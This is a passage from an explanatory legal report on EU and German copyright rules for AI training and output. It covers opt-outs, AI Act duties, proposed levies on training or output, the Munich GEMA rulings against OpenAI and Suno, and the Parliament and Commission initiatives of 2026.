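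A songwriter also cannot easily check whether anyone respects her opt-out. She would need the crawler's logs, the dataset and the model's version history, and she has no right to inspect any of them. eco argues against individual payments on the grounds that modern datasets are so large that nobody can practically list their full contents or identify every rights holder in them. If even the provider cannot tell whose works it holds, the songwriter has little hope of proving that hers were wrongly included.

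Initiative Urheberrecht bases its demand for prior consent partly on these failings. It also expects that most rights holders would opt out if opting out worked. In reply, eco says that asking permission for billions of items is impossible and that the attempt would favour global corporations over European start-ups. It may be true both that most authors would refuse and that nobody can ask them one by one. The remaining options would then be collective licences or a statutory payment, and eco opposes making either compulsory.

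### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the AI Act imposes two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. One is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technology. This supports authors who have opted out in plain language, because a provider of language models can hardly claim to lack software that can interpret such opt-outs.

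Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template calls for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10 per cent by volume of content. According to KIberblick, Szpunar refers rights holders to this summary when they want to check whether a provider has respected their opt-outs. The summary is a starting point at best for an individual author. The songwriter might learn from it that a provider scraped a well-known lyrics site, but not whether the provider took her lyrics.

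Under Recital 106, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. This is in tension with the territoriality of copyright law, because a company that trains entirely in the United States should respect European opt-outs if it wants to sell its model in Europe. A recital can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create a duty by itself, so the courts may yet read Article 53 more narrowly.

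A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds some details. Its signatories agree to obey robots.txt, respect paywalls, keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites and give rights holders a contact for complaints. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. eco complained that the draft went well beyond the Act and created new legal uncertainty.

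The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Any fines go to public funds, and Article 53 gives authors no claim to payment.

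### Silence, refusal or a licence

Unless the songwriter opts out, an AI provider may train on the ballad on her website without owing her payment. If she opts out and the provider complies, the ballad stays out of the training data, but she still earns nothing.

The songwriter is paid only if she opts out and a provider then wants a licence. According to eco, such licensing deals are growing in number and let rights holders share in the value that AI creates. Its examples are mostly media companies and press organisations, which can offer large archives rather than a single ballad. If she is happy for AI providers to use her music, Article 4 gives her no way to be paid for it.

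## The first designs for a payment on AI output, 2023 to 2025

While lawyers argued over whether Article 4 covers AI training, Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposed letting AI providers train without paying. They would pay instead when their finished systems produce texts, pictures or music that can replace human work. The plan is best known from *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), but he had sketched an AI levy in the manuscript *A Tax on Machines* in June 2022, almost six months before the release of ChatGPT.

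### Senftleben's levy

Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, starts from the prediction that journalists, illustrators and musicians will lose commissions to AI systems, which work faster and more cheaply than people. He argues that these systems can compete only because providers trained them on human works. He expects the damage to fall mainly on everyday work such as news articles, illustrations and background music for bars, and less on the fine arts.

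Senftleben modeled the payment on the rules for radio. When a station in the EU plays a commercially released record, the singer and the label cannot forbid it, but the station owes them an "equitable remuneration", which they share. Under his draft clause, the provider of a generative AI system would likewise have to pay if the system's output could substitute for a human author's work.

Senftleben would judge each system in the abstract, by asking whether its output would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. Nobody would have to show that a particular songwriter had lost income because of a particular song. The travel agency's harbour ballad in the Leipzig example would pass this test, but so would a great deal else, because the threshold for originality is low. A chatbot's wedding speech could meet it without taking work from any writer.

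The charge could be a share of the provider's revenue from subscriptions and advertising, or depend on the number of outputs or prompts. Senftleben also wants it to make generated content more expensive. He writes that lawmakers could, in theory, set it high enough to offset AI's lower production costs. In the Leipzig example, the generated song competes with a €1,500 licence, so a charge on that scale would come close to a ban.

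Only collecting societies could claim the money. In 2023 Senftleben wanted them to spend it through social and cultural funds for living authors. His 2025 article also allows payments by genre, perhaps guided by users' prompts. His case for the funds relies on a 2013 ruling about Austria's private copying levy, half of which went to social and cultural institutions. The Court of Justice accepted this as long as the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to the levy and did not exclude foreigners.

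Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar whom Senftleben quotes at length, doubts that collective schemes can work for AI. She argues that there are billions of works, so administration would use up much of the money and individual authors would receive very little. A separate scheme in every country might also make AI too expensive to develop, especially for smaller companies. Senftleben replies that his levy doesn't require calculating a payment for each work. That answers the objection about administrative costs better than the one about small payments, because a fund that pays for a music festival, for example, helps only the songwriters the festival books.

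His main argument for charging for output is that developers would not have to list their sources or negotiate licences while building a model, before they had earned anything. They could also train on small repertoires that are rarely worth a separate deal, which should make the models less biased towards mainstream culture.

Senftleben has changed his position on opt-outs. Robert Staats, an executive board member of the collecting society VG Wort, notes that the 2023 article reserved the payment for rights holders who had not opted out of training. By 2025 Senftleben was advising lawmakers outside Europe to do without opt-outs. Katharina de la Durantaye, who also favours a claim on output, would grant it only where no paid licence exists. Her condition and the one in the 2023 article are the closest precedents for the bargain in the German position.

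### Older and parallel proposals

A generated song may contain nothing that anyone owns, so Senftleben had to justify requiring a payment for it under copyright law. He drew on the *domaine public payant*, or paid public domain, under which people who exploit works whose copyright has expired pay into a fund for living authors. Germans called it the "Goethe penny" (*Goethe-Groschen*). The government included it in its bill for the 1965 Copyright Act, which introduced the copying levy, but parliament left it out. In 1990 the copyright scholar Adolf Dietz revived the idea as a right of the whole "community of authors". Senftleben argues that if payments for using Goethe's plays can support living writers, payments for using unprotected styles and ideas can too. He considers the case for AI stronger because AI models depend on human works, whereas Goethe never needed today's writers.

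Christophe Geiger, a law professor now in Rome, admired the 2023 article but doubted that this part would win support. In his review for Jotwell, he predicted that defenders of the public domain would dislike a charge for using it, even if they sympathised with authors. He preferred a law that permitted training and made providers pay for it, a model he had developed with Vincenzo Iaia. *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) supports a right to such payment by comparing AI training with home taping before 1965, which authors could not monitor either.

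In the United States, Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, proposed letting copyright owners object to the use of their works and making AI providers pay a levy to those who do not object. This resembles the German design, except that their levy compensates for the use of works without a licence rather than for competing output. Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* also combines an opt-out with a levy, but would return the money to the commons.

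The European Parliament's legal affairs committee received a detailed design for a charge on training in July 2025. Lucchi (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, recommended first restoring the rule that training needs consent, and later replacing it with a new exception that would let providers train on any work they can lawfully access and give authors a right to payment that they could not sign away. The draft clause expressly excludes the use of a finished model.

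Lucchi rejects flat levies because they separate payment from the amount of training and the value of the works, and because trading partners might attack them as disguised turnover taxes. The first criticism partly misses Senftleben's levy, which deliberately separates payment from training but which the study's comparison of models wrongly describes as a charge on training. The second criticism is more serious for a levy calculated as a share of revenue. Lucchi does not rule out a charge on output, however, and the study's summary suggests that payments linked to output could be justified where AI content displaces human work.

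A second study, dated December (European Parliament, 2025), used an economic model to compare exceptions, opt-outs and licensing. It also favoured charging for training, through a statutory licence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, the study acknowledges that an independent authority would have to set the royalty rate.

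### Staats's lecture

On 10 November 2025, Staats told a conference of the Initiative Urheberrecht in Berlin that authors should receive both a licence fee for training and a payment for output. He spoke for himself, not for VG Wort. The written version, *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, describes his proposals as contributions to a discussion.

He would first remove AI training from the text-and-data-mining exception. Rights holders gain nothing from an unpaid exception, he argues, so most will eventually opt out, and better opt-out tools will shrink the exception further. Requiring a licence from the start would be simpler. To help authors negotiate, lawmakers could consider obliging AI developers to enter into contracts and making it easier to prove that a developer used a work.

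Staats proposes a new exclusive right that would cover anything a system generates after training on an author's work, even if nobody can recognise the work in it. Enforcing that right against countless users would be hopeless, so the same law would permit the use of output in return for payment. This permission would apply only if the output keeps a sufficient distance from any particular source work and the rights holders have licensed the training.

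To claim the payment, a collecting society would only need to show that works of a certain type are likely to be used for training. Staats borrows this test from the copying levy, which also depends on typical use. Songs are obvious training material for a music generator, so the songwriter in Leipzig would not have to prove that anyone had used her ballad.

Unlike Senftleben, Staats would charge the "deployer" of an AI system, the AI Act's term for a person or body that uses such a system under its own authority and not just for personal, non-professional purposes. The travel agency that put a generated ballad in its commercial would apparently have to pay, but a couple who generate a song for their wedding would not. Staats suggests charging a percentage of what the deployer earns from the output. This makes sense for a company that sells generated music, but it is much harder to work out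 how much a travel agency earns from 30 seconds of piano music in a commercial.

His second condition, that the permission applies only where the training was licensed, could also cause trouble. A single unlicensed song among millions might make the use of the output unlawful, and the agency could not check. The rule would need to tolerate some gaps in licensing, or come with a guarantee from the provider, before businesses could rely on it.

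De la Durantaye regards a licence for training plus a payment for output as paying twice. Staats answers that there are two uses and two payers, since the provider trains the model and the deployer exploits what it generates. Copyright often works like this. A label pays a songwriter to put her song on a record, and a radio station pays again to broadcast it. GEMA had already built both payments into a licence for AI companies. Staats writes in *Update KI* that this licence covers training as well as later uses such as background music. The provider would probably pass its licence fees on to the deployer, though, who could end up bearing both payments.

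Staats also rejects Senftleben's original plan to spend all the money on social and cultural funds. He says the money comes from works still in copyright and should go to their rights holders, though the plan might suit works in the public domain, such as Goethe's plays.

### Charging for training or for output

A charge on training requires some knowledge of what data the provider used. Lucchi accepts that nobody can itemise a modern dataset and would instead estimate its contents from the summaries that the AI Act requires and the music and film industries' rights databases. The formula would start from each source's share of the tokens, the small units into which providers divide their data, and give more weight to some types of content. If newspapers and web forums each supplied 2 per cent of the tokens, and journalism had three times the weight of forum posts, the newspapers would receive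 three times as much money as the forums.

An output charge is easier to collect because anyone can see what kind of content a service generates. But the societies still have to decide how to divide the money between songwriters and novelists, and they may need the same estimates to do it. Under a charge that ignores training data, a company that had licensed every song it used would owe as much as one that had licensed none, unless lawmakers adopted something like de la Durantaye's condition.

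The clearest advantage of charging for output is that the charge also reaches models trained abroad. Lucchi's scheme permits, for a fee, copying that EU law would otherwise forbid. A company that trains in Virginia copies under American law, so it arguably doesn't need to buy that permission. The EU could make payment a condition of selling in Europe, but that condition would raise the same doubts about territoriality as the AI Act's rule on opt-outs. Senftleben's levy applies to every provider that offers its service in the EU, wherever it trains its models.

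Neither kind of charge measures harm to authors very well. A company that trained a model on song lyrics but used it only to answer customer complaints would owe a training fee, even though songwriters lost nothing. An output charge at least rises as people use the system more. But if it is a percentage of a chatbot provider's total revenue, much of it will come from customers who wanted help with spreadsheets or recipes. A percentage of a music generator's revenue would track songwriters' losses more closely. Lucchi narrows the difference between the two charges by letting the training fee reflect the commercial value of the finished model.

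Free models are a problem for both designs. A university that trains a model and gives it away would owe a training fee with no income to pay it from. Lucchi therefore proposes small fixed contributions for non-profit versions of open models that stay below a threshold, for example 250 hours of computing on a single AI chip or €750,000 in turnover. In 250 hours, about ten days, one chip can adapt an existing model but can't train a large one. Under a levy on revenue, the university would owe nothing. But if a company downloaded the model, generated 10,000 background tracks and sold them, a levy on providers might miss those sales. Staats's proposal handles this case better because it charges deployers, and the company selling the tracks is a deployer with revenue to share.

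### Whether competition can create a debt

Photographers took much of the portrait trade from painters in the nineteenth century, and around 1930 sound film put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. Copyright gave the painters and musicians no claim, because their rivals had not copied their work. Copyright leaves styles and ideas free partly so that newcomers can compete. If a song that infringes nothing could require a payment just because it draws customers away from musicians, it would be hard to explain why a cheap library of human-made stock music should not pay as well.

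Some scholars who want AI companies to pay authors accept this point about output. Giancarlo Frosio would use a levy to fund human art, but in a passage that Senftleben quotes, he ties the levy to the use of works for training. Three days after Staats's lecture, Geiger (2025) told a Munich conference in *Models for Author's Remuneration for GenAI uses* that generated content often contains none of a work's protected expression.

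The reply is that AI providers build these competitors out of the works they displace, whereas the camera could be invented without copying portraits. According to heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives*, Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, defends a levy by arguing that good generative models depend crucially on human-made works. Senftleben adds that authors have a legitimate interest in not having their own works used to destroy their market.

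This reply is strongest when the output payment is treated as a deferred payment for training. The provider copied the songs to train its model, which copyright does govern, but payment isn't due until the model earns money. Copying levies already separate payment from copying, since the importer of a hard drive pays for copies that its customers make later. On this view, the travel agency's ballad only triggers payment for the earlier copying.

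But if the levy is a late payment for training, European law must be able to charge for that training. If the copying took place in Virginia, the territoriality objection returns and the levy loses much of its advantage. The paid public domain avoids this problem because it does not depend on copying, but it does not resolve the objection about the stock-music library. Senftleben offers the two justifications as alternatives. A law that has to reach American providers and justify charging them would probably need some of each.

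Staats proposes a new exclusive right under which using AI output would count by law as using its source works. He cites the law professor Karl Riesenhuber, who regards such output as a collective reproduction of those works even under existing law, but Staats thinks this view is too uncertain to rely on.

The argument from dependence is also stronger for authors as a group than for any individual author. A music generator couldn't exist without songs, but it would sound the same without the ballad from Leipzig. The argument therefore supports paying songwriters from a common fund, but is little help in deciding how much the ballad's writer should receive.

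## Court rulings on AI and copyright, November 2025 to 2026

On 11 November 2025, the day after Staats's lecture, the regional court in Munich (Landgericht München I) ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the court also ruled for GEMA against the American music generator Suno.

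GEMA won both cases because it could show the judges recognisable versions of its members' songs. A rights holder whose work never reappears in AI output has much less evidence to present.

### GEMA v OpenAI

The lyrics included "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a party hit by Kristina Bach, and "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", a popular children's Christmas song. As evidence, GEMA submitted chats in which someone had asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title. The chatbot had replied with much of the original text, sometimes with added lines.

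OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the answers, because ChatGPT generates nothing until someone enters a prompt.

The court compared the answers with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the matching passages were so long and distinctive. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them in the legal sense. German law covers copying in any form, so it did not matter that the words existed only as probabilities spread across the parameters, or that nobody could find a particular line there.

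The court held that the text-and-data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI. It accepted that the exception can cover the copies a provider makes while preparing and analysing its training data, but reasoned that a lyric that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. The exception is also based on the assumption that mining only extracts information and does not affect the author's income. On this reasoning, memorised works fall outside the exception whether or not the rights holder has opted out.

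The court also held OpenAI liable for the answers because the company had chosen the training data and built the models, while the prompts did little more than name a song. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports the principle as applying to simple prompts, so a court could rule differently when a user works hard to extract a text.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics in this way, disclose how it had used them and pay damages. It dismissed only GEMA's claim that garbled versions of the lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

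The judgment does not forbid training on song lyrics. GEMA would probably have lost if OpenAI's models had been trained on the same nine songs but could not reproduce the lyrics.

### GEMA v Suno

Suno turns a short description or lyrics into a finished recording. More than 10 million people had used it by May 2024, and a $10 monthly subscription buys 500 tracks that customers may use commercially, according to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026). That is two cents a track, compared with the €1,500 that the travel agency in the Leipzig example would have paid for a licence.

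GEMA sued Suno in January 2025, this time over the music rather than the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had copied the recordings from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", a technical barrier that hides and keeps changing each file's address. It had then trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings. Suno did not dispute that these six songs were among them.

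To test the generator, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop", but no instructions about the tune. They did this 338 times, including 176 times for "Atemlos" and four for "Mambo No. 5". They submitted the outputs that showed the resemblance most clearly. Suno objected that the lyrics had steered the model, because the number and stress of the syllables largely determine a song's rhythm and melody. GEMA replied that the lyrics affect little beyond the stress.

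GEMA's argument is stronger. Composers have often set the same poem to quite different tunes, so a model that outputs the familiar one has very likely learned it. But picking the best of 176 attempts makes the generator look more consistent than it was, and GEMA lost one of its claims because of the repetition. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not consider the songs "made available" to the public at a time of the user's choosing if a user might need 176 attempts to get one. GEMA won on the broader right of communication to the public instead.

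Suno also argued that its parameters have too little room for even 1 per cent of the training data, and asked why a model would have kept these six songs. The first point shows that the model cannot have memorised everything, but it could still have memorised some songs. Repetition could explain why it would have kept these six. Research on language models has found that they are more likely to memorise material that occurs many times in their training data, and these songs are hits with many copies online.

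The court found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the songs. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany so that users there could hear their tracks without delay, and this brought the memorised copies under German law. The judges again refused to apply the text-and-data-mining exception to such copies and again held the provider liable for the output.

The court applied American law to the training itself. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts apply the law of the country for which a claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. Suno relied on fair use, an American defence that can excuse unlicensed copying. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work.

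According to SKW Schwarz, the Munich judges researched American law themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute, and decided all four points against Suno. In their view, Suno had made nothing new from the songs, because its recordings closely resembled them. They treated the evasion of YouTube's barrier as evidence of bad faith. They also cited online tutorials on making cover versions with Suno as a sign that its output replaces the originals.

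This part of the judgment is probably the most vulnerable on appeal. American judges are still working out how fair use applies to AI, and the Munich court took no expert advice on that question. Its reasoning also depends heavily on six songs that reappeared in the output, which are weak evidence of whether copying the millions of other recordings was lawful.

The court prohibited Suno from copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany, and offering or generating recognisable versions there. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. GEMA can enforce these prohibitions before the judgment becomes final if it provides security of €150,000 for each one.

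DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reported that Suno must also disclose how it used four of the songs and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court has not yet quantified. GEMA had not asked for money for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". One of the three writers of those songs had not signed the agreement giving GEMA the AI rights.

When the judges announced the ruling against Suno, they explained that having the copyright policy and summary of training content required by the AI Act does not release a provider from liability, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it would consider all its options, including an appeal, Schwarzkopp reports.

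GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the ruling as confirmation that AI providers need a licence for GEMA's repertoire and must pay for it. Morrison Foerster, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, reads it more narrowly, as holding that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model then reproduces the works in response to fairly simple prompts. The narrower reading fits the court's reasoning better, since the court decided even the question of fair use on the output's resemblance to the works.

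### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice could overturn parts of the Munich court's approach, but it has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject began with a 579-word article about a Hungarian pop singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The publisher Like Company ran the article on one of its news sites in July 2023 (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). Google's chatbot Gemini later summarised it for a user, and the publisher sued.

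In April 2025 a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two were whether a chatbot's answer can make an article available to the public and whether the answer can count as a reproduction by the provider. According to the law firm William Fry, the other two were whether training a language model reproduces the works and, if so, whether the text-and-data-mining exception permits it.

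Google denies infringement. It argues that the articles were already accessible online, that Gemini generates answers from learned patterns without storing or retrieving the originals, and that any resemblance is incidental, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar left the training questions unanswered, partly for lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also reasoned that training falls outside the press publishers' right, which covers only online uses of an article.

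*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes two routes to infringement in Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers. The chatbot may have obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting past a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would hold the provider liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

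A chatbot could still retell the facts in new words, even if readers then stopped visiting the newspaper's website. The publisher would be in a similar position to the songwriter in Leipzig, who lost a customer to a song that didn't copy her work.

The judges are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged them to be cautious because the facts of the case were unclear. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will rule on chatbots that retrieve articles and leave training for another case. The Munich court declined to refer its own questions in the Suno dispute, so the appeal courts may have to refer the question of whether a memorised song is a copy under EU law.

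### Rulings in favour of AI providers

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them, although she later allowed Getty to appeal. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain.

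The GEMA and Getty rulings may differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show whole verses that ChatGPT had reproduced, whereas Getty's argument about the model did not depend on its reproducing particular photographs. The Hamburg appeal court's ruling for LAION in December 2025 also favours AI developers, but it concerned building a dataset, not a finished model.

In June 2025 two US federal judges in San Francisco held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. *Bartz v Anthropic* concerned the maker of the chatbot Claude, and *Kadrey v Meta* concerned Meta's Llama models. Neither group of authors had shown that a model's output closely resembled their books. Reed Smith notes that the Munich court relied on this difference from Suno's case when it refused to follow the US rulings.

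The two American judges disagreed about competition from AI output that does not copy existing work. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared it to the competition established authors face when schoolchildren are taught to write well, which copyright does not prevent. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria thought flooding the market with generated books could defeat a fair-use defence, but found the authors had produced no meaningful evidence of such flooding.

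Chhabria's theory addresses the same kind of harm as the German proposal, but under his theory that harm determines whether the original copying was lawful. An author who won on this basis would therefore have a claim for the training, not for each competing book.

Anthropic still had to pay authors because it had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and Alsup did not consider it fair use to keep those copies in a permanent collection. A court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to SKW Schwarz, it covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, or some $1.4 billion. A company that had bought and scanned the same books could have trained on them for the price of the copies.

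### Proving that a provider used a work

Suno accepted that the six songs were in its training data, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a provider denies this. A claimant normally has to prove the facts behind her claim, and German civil procedure has no equivalent of American discovery, which lets each side demand the other's internal documents before trial.

GEMA argued in the Suno case that a provider must explain how a suspicious output came about, because only the provider can look inside its system. German courts sometimes require this of defendants, but the claimant must first give the court a reason to ask. In practice, the claimant needs an output in which people can recognise the work.

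Such an output is easiest to get for famous works, which are more likely to occur many times in the training data. A model may reproduce a famous song after a few prompts but never reproduce an obscure one, even though the copies of both in the dataset could be equally unlawful. GEMA could also pay for hundreds of prompts, private experts and 18 months of litigation, which few individual songwriters could afford.

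Filters make it even harder to prove that a model has memorised a protected work. Suno says it now blocks users from entering protected lyrics word for word and restricts the use of artists' names. These measures prevent some infringing output, as the courts want, but GEMA objected that they do nothing about what the model has memorised. A provider could therefore keep a work in its model and, by filtering more thoroughly, remove the only evidence an outsider could collect.

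### Training in another country

Copyright is territorial, so the Munich court could apply German law only to what happened in Germany, namely the storage of the model on German servers and the output for German users. If Suno had run its model entirely from American servers, German law would have applied only to the output. A provider could therefore avoid German law on storage by hosting its model abroad, though its service would be slightly slower for German users.

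The court could consider the American training only because the Collecting Societies Act lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. The Munich judges read this as including claims over copying abroad, as long as there is a related case in Germany. Reed Smith points out that authors, labels and publishers who sue for themselves cannot use the rule. The court still decided GEMA's claim over the American training under American law, and Justice Minister Hubig later cited that result in arguing that a rule covering only training does not go far enough.

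Szpunar sees no territorial obstacle to applying the press publishers' right to Gemini's answers. He also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but he considers that part of his opinion hypothetical. The Court may well decide the case without settling that question.

Suppose a novelist in Kassel published a crime novel in 2015 that sold 4,000 copies. An American AI provider copied it in Virginia and trained a chatbot on it. When she asks the chatbot for the novel's first page, it makes one up. It can describe the plot, as could anyone who had read the reviews. The provider's subscribers use the chatbot to write crime stories set in Kassel.

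She has no claim over those stories if nothing in them is recognisably hers. The provider may run the model on a server in Frankfurt, but she can't show that the model contains her book, and it may have memorised none of it. The only other basis for a claim is the copying in Virginia, to which German copyright law does not apply.

A German court could in principle judge that copying under American law, as the Munich court did. But the novelist cannot use the rule for collecting societies. If she gave VG Wort the necessary rights, it would still have to connect her claim to an infringement in Germany. She could try the general rule that GEMA cited as a fallback, which allows German courts to hear some claims against foreign companies with assets in Germany. She would still have to prove that her novel was in the dataset.

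Suing in the United States would help a German novelist with proof, because discovery could give her lawyers access to the training data. The provider would plead fair use. If it had bought her novel and scanned it, the Anthropic ruling suggests that she would lose. If it had taken the book from a pirate library, she would have a better case but might not recover much money. The Anthropic settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and a German novelist without an American edition would rarely have registered. Without timely registration, she could not claim the statutory damages that made the case so expensive for Anthropic, and would have to prove her actual loss or the provider's profits from the infringement.

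Moving the training to Frankfurt would bring it under German law, but the text-and-data-mining exception would probably allow it if the provider had lawful access to the novel and nobody had opted out on her behalf. She would still have to find out about it. If the provider instead published a complete list of its training data, she could prove that it had used her novel, but American law would still govern the copying in Virginia.

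## Parliament, the Commission and German interest groups, January to October 2026

The novelist in Kassel would have an easier case if courts presumed that the AI provider had used her book unless the provider proved otherwise. The European Parliament asked for a rule of this kind on 10 March 2026. That year the European Commission began preparing new copyright legislation, and German associations told officials in Berlin and Brussels what they wanted from it. The main creators' groups were open to a payment that covered AI output, but they did not offer to let providers train on works for free in return.

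### Parliament's resolution

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was responsible for the resolution. The legal affairs committee backed it in January by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*. The full Parliament adopted the resolution, which has no legal force, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

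In the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), members favoured voluntary licences that would let rights holders decide whether AI companies may use their works, and at what price. They wanted the Commission to help collecting societies set up these licences for each sector where that makes sense. They opposed a global licence that would let providers train their models in exchange for a flat-rate payment. They also asked the Commission to look for a way to make providers pay immediately for works they had already used without a licence.

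Members also recognised the kind of harm the songwriter in Leipzig suffered, writing that generative AI competes directly with creators by imitating human work cheaply and in huge quantities. But they sought compensation for lost business only for the press, asking the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets if their systems demonstrably divert readers and revenue. Lost business is easier to show for a newspaper, which can count its visitors before and after a chatbot starts summarising its articles, than for the songwriter, who doesn't know that the travel agency ever considered her ballad.

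The resolution's preamble goes further on transparency than its demands. It calls for an itemised list of every protected work a provider has used for training, wherever the training took place. Such a list would name the Kassel novel, whereas the summary required by the AI Act might name only a website that hosted it. The demands mention "source documentation", which providers would give to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), with due regard for trade secrets. Crawlers that fetch pages while a chatbot is answering would have to identify themselves to website operators, and AI companies would have to keep detailed records of what they crawl.

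The presumption is meant to enforce these duties. If a provider has not fully met them, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work for training or retrieval. The provider could rebut this by showing that the work was not in its data. If the claimant won, the provider would also have to pay her reasonable legal costs. If eco is right that nobody can list the full contents of a modern dataset, the presumption would apply to almost every large model, including in cases brought by authors whose works the provider had never used.

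Even then, American law would govern any copying in Virginia. Members therefore wanted EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever its provider trained it, and wanted to exclude models that do not comply.

In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to explore ways of making licences easier to conclude, at prices that respect a work's market value, and of strengthening rights holders' position in enforcement. It did not commit to the presumption, to payment for past uses or to applying EU law to training abroad.

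The Commission was more specific about opt-outs. It was finishing a study of a central register that would identify works by digital fingerprints, which software calculates from the content. A provider could check each file against the register before training. If the songwriter had registered her ballad, her objection would also cover the copies on streaming services and in holiday videos, where she cannot add a notice. Parliament had asked for a similar register at the EUIPO. She could refuse training more easily with either register, but she would receive no payment from it.

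### The Commission's two consultations

The Commission held a call for evidence from 13 May to 25 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. The call combined a review of the 2019 copyright directive with what the Commission called a targeted initiative for new rules. *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* treats the call as the Commission's first formal confirmation that it planned to legislate again.

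On AI, the Commission asked whether rights holders have enough information about training data, whether licensing needs further help, and whether people need stronger protection against deepfakes, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The text-and-data-mining exceptions were also under review, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The call also covered pirated broadcasts of live events, payments for foreign sound recordings, and research. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, counted 432 responses in *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026).

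A second, more detailed consultation on the same four subjects ran from 29 September to 3 November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), the Commission invited rights holders, AI providers, collecting societies, research organisations, consumer groups and national authorities, among others. Governments could therefore formally submit their own ideas.

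The headings on AI in the European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, refer to licensing, enforcement and imitations of performers. None mentions a statutory payment, so the questionnaire did not obviously lead towards a payment for output. Respondents who wanted to raise other options could attach documents at the end.

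The question of foreign sound recordings may also matter for AI. Senftleben modelled his levy on the radio payment to performers and record labels, and the question is whether foreign artists should receive that payment. One option is reciprocity, under which the EU would pay artists from another country only if that country paid European artists. A payment for AI output would raise the same question about American songwriters, whose works presumably make up a large part of any music generator's training data.

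The Commission said the AI part of its initiative aimed to improve creators' remuneration and make it easier for AI providers to use protected works. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), which follows the French AI company Mistral's call for a content levy, argues that these two aims conflict. Stricter rules on opt-outs make it harder for developers to get data, while broader exceptions leave rights holders unpaid.

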